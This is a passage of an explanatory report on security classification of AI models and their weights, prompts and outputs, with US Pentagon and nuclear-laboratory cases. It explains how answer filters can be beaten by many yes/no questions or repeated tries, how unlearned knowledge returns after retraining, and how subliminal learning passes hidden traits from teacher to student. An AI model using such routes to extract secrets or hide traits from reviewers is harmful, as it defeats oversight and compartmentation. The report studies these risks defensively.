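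American courts have accepted compilation as a reason for secrecy. In 1982 an appeals court let the Army withhold readiness ratings for all 168 of its major combat units from a reporter, although an Army regulation listed the ratings for a single unit as unclassified. A lower court had ordered their release, partly because different people could have requested the ratings one at a time. The Army had already removed that possibility by classifying each unit's ratings as Confidential, as Quist's approach would recommend.

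Supporters also argue that secrecy makes an adversary spend time and money repeating the work. Quist rejected this argument where the work was clerical, and cheap AI agents weaken it further. The argument is more convincing when experts have improved the model. Army engineers might choose the most reliable public sources and check the model's answers against real movements. An adversary who stole that model would learn which clues to trust, and could not get the same help from a commercial chatbot. If the engineers used secret movement records to correct the weights, the inheritance rule would already apply.

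Critics worry that governments could use the idea to stop people from discussing public facts. The White House order's ownership condition limits this danger, because officials can classify the Army's model but not a newspaper's own map of troop movements. Government employees have less protection, since those who signed secrecy agreements may have to submit their writing for review before publication. Agencies can also refuse requests for records, as the Army did. The objection is therefore stronger when it concerns secrecy about the government's own records and models. Requiring officials to identify the exact association would help limit that secrecy.

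### Nuclear weapons information is different

The ownership condition does not protect private developers in the same way when their models deal with nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers Restricted Data, which includes data on designing and making nuclear weapons and producing the material for them, unless the government has declassified it. This information is often called "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone creates it, without an official's original classification decision.

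Quist thought it generally futile to classify information whose spread the government could not control, but he noted that the definition of Restricted Data does not explicitly require government ownership or control. On a plain reading of the Act, a private company's model trained only on textbooks and published papers could therefore produce Restricted Data, though only if it generated a correct design detail that was still secret.

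The conflict with free speech is much greater here. In 1979 the government got a court order that temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the Act could lawfully block such an article.

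It is also unclear how the Atomic Energy Act applies to a model's weights. If only the model's answer is Restricted Data, anyone who keeps the weights could generate it again. If the weights are Restricted Data too, a company could possess a nuclear secret without knowing it, because nobody had asked the model a question that revealed it. A filter on nuclear conversations, such as the one Anthropic developed with the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, does not settle the legal status of the model's weights.

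Even testing the model is difficult, because the company's engineers may not know whether a design detail is correct, and a government expert who confirms it reveals the secret. Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance, which Quist quotes, addresses this risk. A compilation of unclassified information is generally unclassified, but officials may classify the fact that it is complete or that it represents an official evaluation. The same paragraph could therefore be more sensitive coming from a model that a weapons laboratory had tested than from a public chatbot.

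## How does the way a model is used affect its classification?

Using a language model to summarise or answer questions about Secret documents does not change its weights, so the model's own classification normally stays the same. The questions, answers, logs and temporary files do become classified. If someone trains the model on the documents, the weights need a new classification decision.

### Prompts, retrieval and training

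Suppose a ministry has a Secret report that a missile brigade has moved into a disused quarry. An analyst can paste the report into a prompt and ask for a summary. An administrator can add it to a retrieval store, where the system looks it up when a question calls for it. Engineers can also include it in the fine-tuning data. In each case the system could answer "the brigade is in the quarry", but the three methods leave the secret in different places.

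| | Prompt | Retrieval | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the report | The analyst, for one session | The system, when a question calls for it | Engineers, before anyone asks |
| Effect on the weights | None | None | Changes them |
| Where the secret ends up | Prompt, cache, log and answer | The store and its index, then the prompt, cache, log and answer | The training files, perhaps the weights, and perhaps any later answer |
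| How to remove it | Clear the session and the logs | Also delete the document and its index entries | Retrain without it |
| How to limit who sees it | Restrict the session and its logs | Check each user's permissions | Restrict the whole model |

The temporary files are easy to overlook. When a language model processes a prompt, the server computes lists of numbers for each token and keeps them in memory, so that it doesn't have to process the whole prompt again for every new word. Some services keep this cache for a while after the answer, in case the user asks another question about the same document. The cache can't be read as text, but it is a working copy of the report and needs the same protection. A retrieval store also holds a hidden copy, because its index usually represents each passage as a vector, a list of numbers used to find passages with similar meanings. Deleting the report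 but not its vectors leaves some of its information in the store.

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, also warns that an attacker might reconstruct an answer from indirect signs, such as how much time or power the system used to produce it.

A prompt can later become training data. According to ANSSI, developers sometimes retrain a model on its users' questions and answers, so an organisation has to reconsider access rights each time. If the ministry fine-tuned the model on analysts' ratings of answers about the quarry, it would be training on Secret information even if the training set contained no reports. ANSSI recommends avoiding continuous learning (in which a model learns from whatever users send it) as far as possible.

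### An unclassified model on a secret network

Weights that anyone can download remain unclassified on a Secret network, but copies are harder to move off it. Classified information could have got into a copy by accident, or someone could have hidden it there. Staff therefore handle a copy as Secret until a check shows that it contains only the public weights.

That check is easier for weights than for most files. Engineers can calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly differ if even one bit of the file has changed, and compare it with the hash of the public version. If they match, nothing was added to the file on the network. The ministry may still want to hide where the copy came from, because that would reveal which model it uses. Engineers usually don't need to bring the file back, since they can download another copy.

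Similarly, in August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which designs American nuclear weapons, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3, a commercial model with private weights, on a classified network. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), as excerpted by van der Weij on the forum LessWrong, describes an OpenAI representative arriving in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. Scientists at first used the model for many kinds of research. The laboratory moved Venado to the classified network in August so that they could also use it for weapons work.

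The briefcases and guards protected a trade secret of OpenAI's, as o3 was already a commercial product. Neither account mentions a security classification for the weights. Connecting the computer to a different network changed what scientists could ask the model, though it would not have altered the weights. The laboratory's plans for Venado include studies of how plutonium ages. If a question contained secret weapons data, the prompt, the log and probably the answer would be classified. If OpenAI had asked for the disks back after that, the laboratory would probably have had to refuse, because the machine would have processed secrets. OpenAI would have lost little, as it presumably kept the original weights.

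### The Pentagon's plan to train on secrets

In March 2026, the Pentagon was discussing a plan to let companies train copies of their models on classified data, which would put secrets into the models' weights. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests one reason for the plan is that a model trained on secret records could give more detailed answers about situations that resemble past ones the public never heard about. According to The Decoder, earlier training contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data. The March report was therefore the first known sign that makers of large language models, such as OpenAI and xAI, might train them on classified data.

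The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. An American official could probably classify the weights as well, even if a company trained them, because the White House order covers information produced for the government.

According to Engadget, Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, worried that if the whole department shared one model, staff could get information from it that they were not cleared to see, even though the public would not have access to the military versions. In the quarry case, the brigade's location might have come from an agent whose reports only twenty people may read. A supply officer who doesn't know the agent exists could learn the location by asking the shared model.

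*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes two former CIA analysts on the same problem. Emily Harding, now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls it a catch-22, since a model that learns enough to be useful also "knows too much". Brian Raymond says that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Raymond runs Unstructured, a company that prepares documents for retrieval systems, so he has a commercial reason to warn against training. But ANSSI, which sells no such product, gives similar advice on training.

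The Pentagon's publicly known progress since then has been mainly in deployment. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reports that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks. Three days later, Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, listed eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's category for cloud services that hold information up to Secret, and at the higher Impact Level 7.

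*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to its approved tools at the end of August, after months of security testing. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* describes this version, ChatGPT Mil, and another model, Grok for Government, as tailored to military users. Their release is distinct from the March plan because both run on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. By early December, no public announcement had confirmed that the Pentagon had begun training such models on classified data.

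The Pentagon's break with Anthropic suggests a practical argument against training models on classified documents. After the two fell out over limits on military use, the department began replacing Anthropic's models on its classified systems. By 10 September, about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other companies' models, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters, including Vincent. When a model only receives classified documents as input, its replacement can use the same documents and retrieval stores. If the Pentagon had trained Anthropic's models on those documents, it would have had to repeat the training with each new model and guard or destroy the old weights. Michael said the department wanted several suppliers because the leading company changes every month, or perhaps every week. The more often the Pentagon switches models, the more it would have to spend on such training.

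Other parts of the government still see a need to train models. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, said the agency would have to train and repeatedly retrain models on its classified datasets. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* also quotes Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia National Laboratories, who said that commercial language models often fall short on questions that matter to NNSA because they cannot access its specialised data.

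### Designs for users with different clearances

The most direct answer to Mehta's concern is to train a separate model for each classification level. People cleared only to Secret use a model trained on nothing higher, while those with Top Secret clearance can use one trained on data from both levels. This stops Top Secret information from reaching people without the clearance, but two people at the same level may belong to different compartments. With *n* compartments, a user could belong to any of 2ⁿ combinations, including none, so ten compartments give 1,024 combinations.

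Most of those combinations would have no members, but suppose fifty do. A full copy of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at the usual precision, so fifty copies would need about 700 gigabytes. That much storage is cheap, but retraining and testing the copies whenever a compartment's data changes would cost more.

Add-on weights avoid most of this duplication. Engineers train one small file for each compartment and load only the files that a particular user may use:

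*w*(user) = *w*(base) + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ

Each Δ is the change that one compartment's data made to the base model, and *k* is the number of compartments the user belongs to. Ten files can serve all 1,024 combinations of compartments. The model in use does not contain the secrets of any compartment the user has not joined, so no question can extract them.

Engineers train each add-on with the base model alone, so the add-ons may not work well together. If two of them change the same weight in the same direction, the combined change can be too large. Engineers would have to test the combinations that people use, or train a joint add-on for each of the most common ones. A joint add-on would belong to every compartment whose data went into it.

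Large models can also have separable parts built in. Many current language models use a "mixture of experts", in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, the experts. In simplified form, the output of such a layer for an input *x* is:

*y* = *g*₁(*x*) *E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂(*x*) *E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*ₘ(*x*) *E*ₘ(*x*)

*E* is each expert's output and *g* is the weight the router gives it. An administrator can switch off expert 2 for a particular user by setting *g*₂ to zero. This would not protect a compartment's data in an ordinary model, because engineers train all the experts together and any of them may hold traces of any document. The switch works only if each expert learns from a single compartment's data and the router and shared layers learn from no compartment's data. The design then works like add-on files, but the experts are usually larger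 and can learn more.

Retrieval leaves the secrets in a database, where software can check permissions. A user may read a document if

*level*(user) ≥ *level*(document), and *compartments*(document) ⊆ *compartments*(user)

The system has to apply this test before the model receives anything. German gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and can search only a library of documents for that work. If she asks about agents in China, the system finds nothing, because the library has no such documents and the model never trained on any.

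The test depends on accurate markings, so a document missing its codeword will reach the wrong people. It also doesn't cover need-to-know, which someone has to record and update as people change jobs, or facts that are harmless separately but sensitive together, as in the tests by Patil and colleagues.

Retrieval can replace training on facts, such as where a brigade is, but not training for a skill. The launcher detector has to recognise vehicles under nets in images it wasn't trained on, and that ability has to be in its weights. A ministry may therefore need both retrieval for reports and small trained models with restricted access for jobs such as image recognition.

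A prototype from the American nuclear weapons laboratories solves a different problem. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore each hold data that they cannot easily share. Under a method called federated learning, each laboratory trains a copy of the same model on its own data, and software then averages the three sets of weights and sends the result back for the next round:

*w*(average) = (*w*(Sandia) + *w*(Los Alamos) + *w*(Livermore)) / 3

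The documents stay where they are, according to Homeland Security Newswire, and a memorandum between the three laboratories allows them to exchange weights. But the weights carry information. Even if Sandia received only the average, it could multiply that by three and subtract its own weights to get the sum of the other two laboratories' weights. If the laboratories did this with Secret data, the inheritance rule would make every file they exchanged at least Secret. The method also produces a single model that combines what all three have learned, so it would not stop a user at one laboratory from getting another's secrets. It would suit laboratories whose users may all see the results but whose original files cannot be moved.

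### Why filtering the answers is weaker

A ministry could instead train one model on all its data and add a filter that removes whatever the user is not allowed to see. ANSSI recommends filtering sensitive information out of answers, limiting their length and hiding the model's prediction scores. It presents these measures as extra layers of defence, not as a replacement for its advice on training data.

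A filter has to recognise a secret in any wording. It could block the name of the quarry, but the supply officer might ask whether it is safe to drive past the quarry on Tuesday. If the model says no because of the agent's report, its answer reveals part of the secret. In principle, about 49 yes-or-no questions are enough to locate a site anywhere on Earth to within a square metre, provided that each question halves the area and the model always answers correctly. A filter that checks one answer at a time could miss this, because each answer is only "yes" or "no".

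Even a good filter fails if users can try often enough. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of the answers that contain a secret, and its misses are random. The chance that at least one of 100 such answers gets through is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The ministry could limit the number of questions or look for suspicious patterns, but an honest analyst may also ask dozens of questions about one site. The filter also needs information about every compartment's secrets to recognise them, which makes it one of the most sensitive parts of the system.

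Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter on its answers. Training the model to refuse doesn't solve this, since Liu and colleagues got memorised books out of chatbots by fine-tuning them. A filter therefore does not lower the classification level of the weights. It might justify letting some people use a model whose file they could never receive, but an official would have to be confident that the filter worked for those particular users.

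### Marking what a model writes

*AI Data Security* (2025) advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as the input data, "rather than creating a separate set of guardrails". Classification here covers any system of sorting data by sensitivity, including a company's own. The US National Security Agency wrote the guide with two other American agencies and cybersecurity agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The advice is best practice for a wide audience, including defence contractors, civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

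Staff can apply the rule without judging each answer, and it protects summaries well. But under it, many answers are classified too high. If an analyst pastes in the Secret report on the quarry and asks which public holidays the country has in May, the list of holidays is classified Secret. A translation of one unclassified paragraph from the report would be Secret too.

Under the American intelligence directive, ICD 505, staff could mark the list of holidays unclassified if their agency had found that the AI could not reveal its secret data. If the agency had found that the AI could reveal that data, the list might be marked higher than the report, because the default level covers everything the AI has encountered.

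Retrieval makes over-marking more common because each answer may draw on many documents. Suppose one passage in ten in an archive is Secret and the rest are unclassified. The system gives the model 20 passages for each question, and their classification is a matter of chance. The probability that at least one is Secret is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

Under the guide's rule, nearly nine answers in ten would be Secret, though only a tenth of the archive is. If staff file the answers in the same archive, the share of Secret passages grows. By the time the archive holds as many filed answers as original passages, at least about half of it will be Secret, and so will almost every new answer. This is the same label creep that affected secure computers in the 1960s, but it happens faster because a model can write thousands of summaries a day.

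An analyst who needs an unclassified answer can avoid the problem by telling the system to search only unclassified passages. The system could also cite its sources, so that a person can mark each sentence according to the documents it cites. But citations are not completely reliable, because the model has read all 20 passages before it writes, and a sentence that cites a newspaper may get its emphasis or confidence from a Secret report. Someone still has to read the answer and decide whether it reveals the report.

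The guide's rule can also set the marking too low, because an answer that combines several unclassified facts may need to be marked Secret. A tool that only copies the highest marking among its sources would mark that answer Unclassified.

Marking too much information as secret can hinder military operations. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who said over-classified information may be withheld or held up in review, keeping it from organisations that need it. He said this matters particularly when several countries fight together.

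### Tools that choose a marking

AI might reduce over-marking by judging what a document contains instead of copying the labels of its sources. Gelbard and Hamilton tested this at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, and published the results in September 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*. They trained several kinds of model to sort declassified US government documents into levels such as Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret. DeBERTa, a fairly small language model from 2020, did best on Top Secret documents, recognising just over 70 per cent of them.

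That percentage is the model's recall, the share of Top Secret documents that it labelled Top Secret. Recall matters more here than overall accuracy. If 5 per cent of the documents in a collection are Top Secret, a tool that never uses that label will correctly judge whether a document is Top Secret 95 per cent of the time, but it will miss all the Top Secret documents. The older methods in the study had similar overall accuracy to the language models but found fewer of the Top Secret documents.

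Gelbard and Hamilton also report a "macro F1" score of 0.75. For each level, F1 combines recall with precision, the share of documents given a label that really deserve it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro score averages over the levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. A perfect tool would score 1.

The test used computer-read scans of old documents. These contained errors, and some still included their original markings, which a model could have copied without understanding the rest of the text. The answers counted as correct were past officials' decisions, so a model that learns from officials who marked too much as Secret will tend to do the same and still score well. The researchers caution that their dataset was small and suggest letting a model look up the official classification guides. The model could then apply a current rule, such as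 the threshold for a launcher detector's hit rate, instead of imitating past decisions. More recent models may also do better.

In October 2026, the Pentagon will pilot a set of such tools, the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). Lawrence describes an August notice about ACME in which officials blamed the existing manual process for outdated documents, high error rates and frequent over-classification. They also mentioned a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which AI models the pilot would use.

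Small error rates would matter across 140 million pages. If one page in a hundred were Top Secret and a tool failed to recognise 30 per cent of those, roughly the rate in the Lincoln Laboratory test, it would mark 420,000 Top Secret pages too low. This is an illustration, because no accuracy figures for ACME are public and people may check its suggestions.

Wallin thought automation could help correct markings that people had set too high or too low, and said that most information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he warned that an AI system could misclassify documents faster than people do, and that secrets released by mistake might reach adversaries through allies with weaker computer security. Faster declassification would also give adversaries more information to combine. A tool that assesses each page separately could classify every page correctly and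 still release pages that together reveal a secret.

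## Can a trained model be given a lower classification?

An authorised official can downgrade a model, which means moving it to a lower classification level, or declassify it. To justify either decision, the official would need evidence that the weights no longer reveal the secrets. Most techniques that might supply this evidence are unreliable or make the model worse. Leaving the secrets out of the training data works best, but then the model never learns them.

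### Who can lower the level

Under the White House order, the official who classified the information can downgrade or declassify it while still in the same post. So can a successor or supervisor with classification authority, or anyone the agency has given the power in writing. The Director of National Intelligence has a separate power over information about intelligence sources and methods. Engineers have no such power, so a Secret model they have cleaned stays Secret until one of these officials downgrades or declassifies it.

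If an official made an original decision to classify the weights, the engineers know whom to ask for a lower classification. If the engineers only copied the marking from the training images, the decision presumably belongs to whoever classified those images, which could mean several agencies for a single file of weights.

The order requires officials to declassify information as soon as it stops meeting the standards for secrecy. Members of the public can ask for a review if they describe the material precisely enough for the agency to find it. But a mistaken release is hard to undo, because an agency can reclassify released information only if the agency's head approves this in writing and the information can reasonably be recovered without drawing attention to it. Recovering a weights file this way would be almost impossible once thousands of people had downloaded it. Downgrading a model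 from Top Secret to Secret carries less risk, because the copies stay on government networks.

British defence officials have less discretion, because the Ministry of Defence's rule ties a model's classification to that of its training data, regardless of test results. Read literally, the rule means the originator would have to downgrade the training images before the model could be downgraded.

Evidence about the training data is also not enough to decide whether the launcher detector can be given a lower classification, because its weights may need to stay Secret even if they leak no images. The cloud detector is a better candidate, since the official would mainly need to know whether its weights reveal the images or the satellite.

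### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record in the training data can affect the finished model. Suppose engineers train a model on a dataset *D*, and could also have trained it on *D*′, which is the same except for one record. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models:

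P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

*M*(*D*) is the model that results from training on *D*. P is a probability, because training includes random choices, and *e* is about 2.718. *ε* (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. When *ε* is zero, the record makes no difference to which model training produces, and larger values allow more difference. *δ* (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

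Engineers usually achieve this by changing the training step. For each record in a batch of *B*, the program works out the slope *g*, as in ordinary training. It then shortens any slope that exceeds a fixed length, which is known as clipping, and adds random noise to the total:

*g*(private) = (clip(*g*₁) + clip(*g*₂) + … + clip(*g*_*B*) + noise) / *B*

Clipping limits how far any record can move the weights in one step, and the noise hides movements of that size.

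Suppose one Secret report gives a brigade's location, and the engineers train a model with *ε* = 2. The limit for one record is *e*², or about 7.4. If we ignore *δ*, an adversary who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the report was in the training data could become at most 88 per cent sure by studying the model.

If *k* reports mention the location, removing it from the dataset means changing *k* records. The limit then applies *k* times over, and the factors multiply:

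(*e*^*ε*)^*k* = *e*^(*kε*)

| Reports that mention the location | Factor at *ε* = 2 | What the guarantee still rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *e*² ≈ 7.4 | Going from 50 per cent sure to more than 88 per cent |
| 10 | *e*²⁰ ≈ 485 million | Almost nothing |

With ten reports, an adversary who started with a one-in-a-million suspicion could end up 99.8 per cent sure. This is the mathematical worst case, and a real adversary might learn far less, but the official would no longer have a useful guarantee.

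Secrets are often spread over many records. A code name may appear in hundreds of reports, and all 5,000 satellite images show how sharp the satellite's pictures are. Differential privacy is designed to let a model learn what its records have in common, so a cloud detector trained with it might protect the picture of one airfield while revealing the capability of the satellite's sensor. Engineers could protect the airfield better by treating all its pictures as a single record. But with fewer records, the added noise would make the model less accurate, and the sensor would still be exposed.

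### What differential privacy costs

The largest public test of this method on a language model is VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters. Google trained it from scratch with *ε* of at most 2 and *δ* of about one in nine billion (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). Each record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Some documents could appear in the data up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate record. If a text appeared in seven sequences, the factor would be *e*¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

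In practice the model seems to have memorised very little. Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had produced some.

VaultGemma also does much worse on tests of knowledge than an ordinary model of its size. It answered 11 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 40 per cent for Gemma 3 1B and 6 per cent for GPT-2, a model from 2019. On easy science questions it scored 52 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for Gemma 3 and 51 per cent for GPT-2. Sinha and colleagues judge it about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier.

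Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopaedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. For articles on AI, 43 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 52 per cent of Gemma 3's. The noise added in private training spreads a model's predictions over more possible words, so it is more likely to choose a wrong one. An analyst who asks for a location might prefer no answer to a confident but false one.

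A ministry would be more likely to use private training only for fine-tuning. This leaves the base model's original data unprotected, which matters little if that data contains no state secrets. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, on articles that included subjects it had never seen. For the AI articles, the share of correct claims was:

- 32.9 per cent before fine-tuning
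- 37.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning
- 33.8 per cent after private fine-tuning at *ε* = 16
- 31.6 per cent after private fine-tuning at *ε* = 8

At the stricter setting, the model did no better than it did without fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what the model had already learned.

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Some facts appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data, or 900 times in all. When *ε* was 13 or less, the model learned none of them. The formula guarantees almost no protection for a fact repeated so often, so it can greatly overestimate what a model will retain. However, the experiment measured only how likely the model was to give the right answer, and a determined adversary might still find traces of the facts.

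These results make private training a poor choice for a model that has to contain secret facts, because the noise that hides the facts also stops the model from learning them. It suits a cloud detector better, since thousands of images show what clouds look like and no single image matters much. The official would still have to check what the weights reveal about the satellite.

### Does unlearned information come back?

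Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Engineers rarely need it for a small image classifier, because they can retrain the classifier without the data. It is more attractive for a large language model, which is expensive to retrain from scratch.

Testers need to distinguish information the model has lost from information it has merely stopped giving out. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, divided a set of facts into two groups that revealed as little as possible about each other. They made Llama 3.1 8B unlearn both groups, retrained it on the first and tested it on the second. If the model recalled the second group, it must still have held those facts, because the retraining had not supplied them.

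The researchers tested this with questions on hacking, dangerous biology and the dates of twentieth-century events. The table compares RMU, a widely used method that scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject, with the strongest combination of methods in the study. The figures are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. Guessing would get about 25 per cent on the hacking and biology questions, which have four options.

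| Method | Subject | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Hacking | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU | Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU | Dates | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| New combination | Hacking | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| New combination | Biology | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| New combination | Dates | 68.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

With RMU, about nine tenths of the lost accuracy on hacking came back. Xiao and colleagues explain this by separating the model's internal activity into broad patterns, which many facts share, and narrow ones, which are more specific. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the broad patterns. Retraining on a few facts restores those patterns, and this brings back other facts that depend on them. In their simplified model, the share of a change that retraining reverses is:

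recovery ≈ 1 − *e*^(−*cσ*²*T*)

*T* is the number of retraining steps, *σ*² measures how much of the model's activity the pattern accounts for, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *cσ*² is 0.1 for a broad pattern and 0.001 for a narrow one. After 50 steps, retraining would reverse 99 per cent of the change to the broad pattern but only 5 per cent of the change to the narrow one. The new method therefore concentrates on narrow patterns. It had almost no effect on general knowledge, with the model's score on the hacking test falling from 65.1 to 64.7.

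*KUDA* (2026) presents another promising method, which resisted membership inference, prompts designed to recover the removed knowledge, and an attack that stores the weights at lower precision. The prompt attack raised RMU's accuracy above that of a model retrained without the data. None of these three attacks involved further training, which defeated RMU in the tests by Xiao and colleagues.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) summarises research suggesting that most existing unlearning methods still hide knowledge instead of removing it. Xiao and colleagues also warn against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee, because their tests did not cover every way of recovering information. An official could reasonably use unlearning as an extra precaution for a model that stays Secret, but relying on it to publish the weights would be much riskier.

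### Training a new model on an old one's output

Engineers could leave the Secret model where it is and use it to help train a second, less sensitive one. A generator trained on Secret images could produce artificial images, a form of synthetic data, to train the new model. Alternatively, the new model (the "student") could learn to imitate the answers of the old one (the "teacher"), which is called distillation.

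ANSSI accepts that synthetic or anonymised data can sometimes protect the original information, but warns that attackers may recover it, for example by comparing the new data with other datasets. An image generator that has memorised a Secret picture could reproduce it. Engineers can avoid this by drawing artificial satellite images with ordinary graphics software, although the images would reveal the satellite's capabilities if they matched its exact resolution and colour bands.

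Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's outputs, can limit how much secret information reaches the new model. Suppose the Secret cloud detector labels 10,000 commercial satellite pictures "cloud" or "no cloud", and engineers train a new detector on only those pictures and labels. Each label carries at most one bit, so the new detector can receive at most 10,000 bits of information about the Secret images, far too few for a full copy of even one. If the Secret detector gave a 16-bit confidence score for each picture instead, the limit would rise to 160,000 bits.

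But even 10,000 bits could hold the coordinates of about 200 sites. A cloud detector has no obvious way to pass on coordinates through its labels, but a language model could do so in many ways when it writes thousands of pages for a student. Distillation is also meant to transfer skill, so a student that imitates the launcher detector well would reveal much the same capabilities as its teacher.

Checking a teacher model's output may not reveal everything it passes on to a student model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests further. The researchers told a teacher to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a student on them. The student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite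 animal, although a person reading the numbers would have found nothing about cats.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the size of the add-on file (the LoRA adapter) and vanished when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. With one size of adapter, a student mentioned wolves in 9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50 per cent when it had the same system prompt as in training, and in 13 per cent when it had none. The researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1.

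This gives engineers some ways to reduce the risk, such as retraining all the weights. An earlier follow-up by Schrodi and colleagues also removed the effect by excluding from training the tokens that the teacher and student would predict differently. However, Cloud and colleagues had found the effect in OpenAI's models too, and Nief and colleagues could not examine how the company fine-tunes those models.

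Experiments on subliminal learning weaken one argument for downgrading a student model, which is that reviewers read its training data and found no secrets in it. But the experiments have involved preferences, such as a favourite animal, which take very little information to describe. They do not show that a brigade's location could pass through lists of numbers.

### Removing secrets before training

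If engineers leave every copy of a report out of the training data, the weights can't store it. In differential privacy terms, *ε* and *δ* are both zero for that report, because the training program produces the same model whether the report exists or not. If no classified data remains, the inheritance rule sets no minimum above unclassified, so the model may not need downgrading. The White House order encourages this approach by requiring staff to prepare material at the lowest possible classification whenever practicable.

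O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well such filtering works. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents that might teach dangerous biology. A program first searched for documents containing two or more terms from a list of suspicious words. A small AI model could then review those documents and decide which to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

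The filtered models performed far worse on the subject but no worse on unrelated tasks. Even after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, they still performed worse on the subject than the unfiltered model. Protections that the researchers added after training were much weaker, and some failed even after retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text.

Filters can miss documents they should remove and remove harmless ones. In the last stage of training, the word list alone removed 9.4 per cent of documents, but having the small AI model review the matches reduced this to 5.0 per cent. Nearly half of the documents the list flagged were therefore probably harmless. Similarly, a ministry that filtered out documents containing the word "quarry" might lose many reports on road building.

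Missed documents are the more serious problem. If 2,000 reports in an archive mention the brigade's location and a filter finds 99 per cent of them, the 20 it misses could be enough for a model to learn the location. Sixteen repetitions were nearly enough for a model to learn the random numbers that Tan and colleagues used. Removing every report above a certain marking is more reliable than searching for particular facts, if the markings are correct. A model might still work out the secret by combining the reports that remain.

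The main drawback is that the model lacks whatever it would have learned from the secret data. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on unrelated subjects, but a ministry usually trains on secret data because it wants the model to have the knowledge in that data. A launcher detector trained only on press photographs may have had no overhead images of launchers to learn from, though commercial satellite images would probably be enough to train a cloud detector.

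With a language model, retrieval could make up for some of this loss. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could answer questions on dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They saw this ability as a weakness in a model that anyone can download, but suggested that a company could use it to give trusted users access to a restricted database. A ministry could similarly pair an unclassified model with a Secret database.

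### The nuclear-risk filter

Government experts can also put some of their knowledge into a form they are allowed to share. Anthropic and the NNSA, the American nuclear security agency, did this to build a filter that detects conversations about making nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency had been testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since that April, in what the company believed was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

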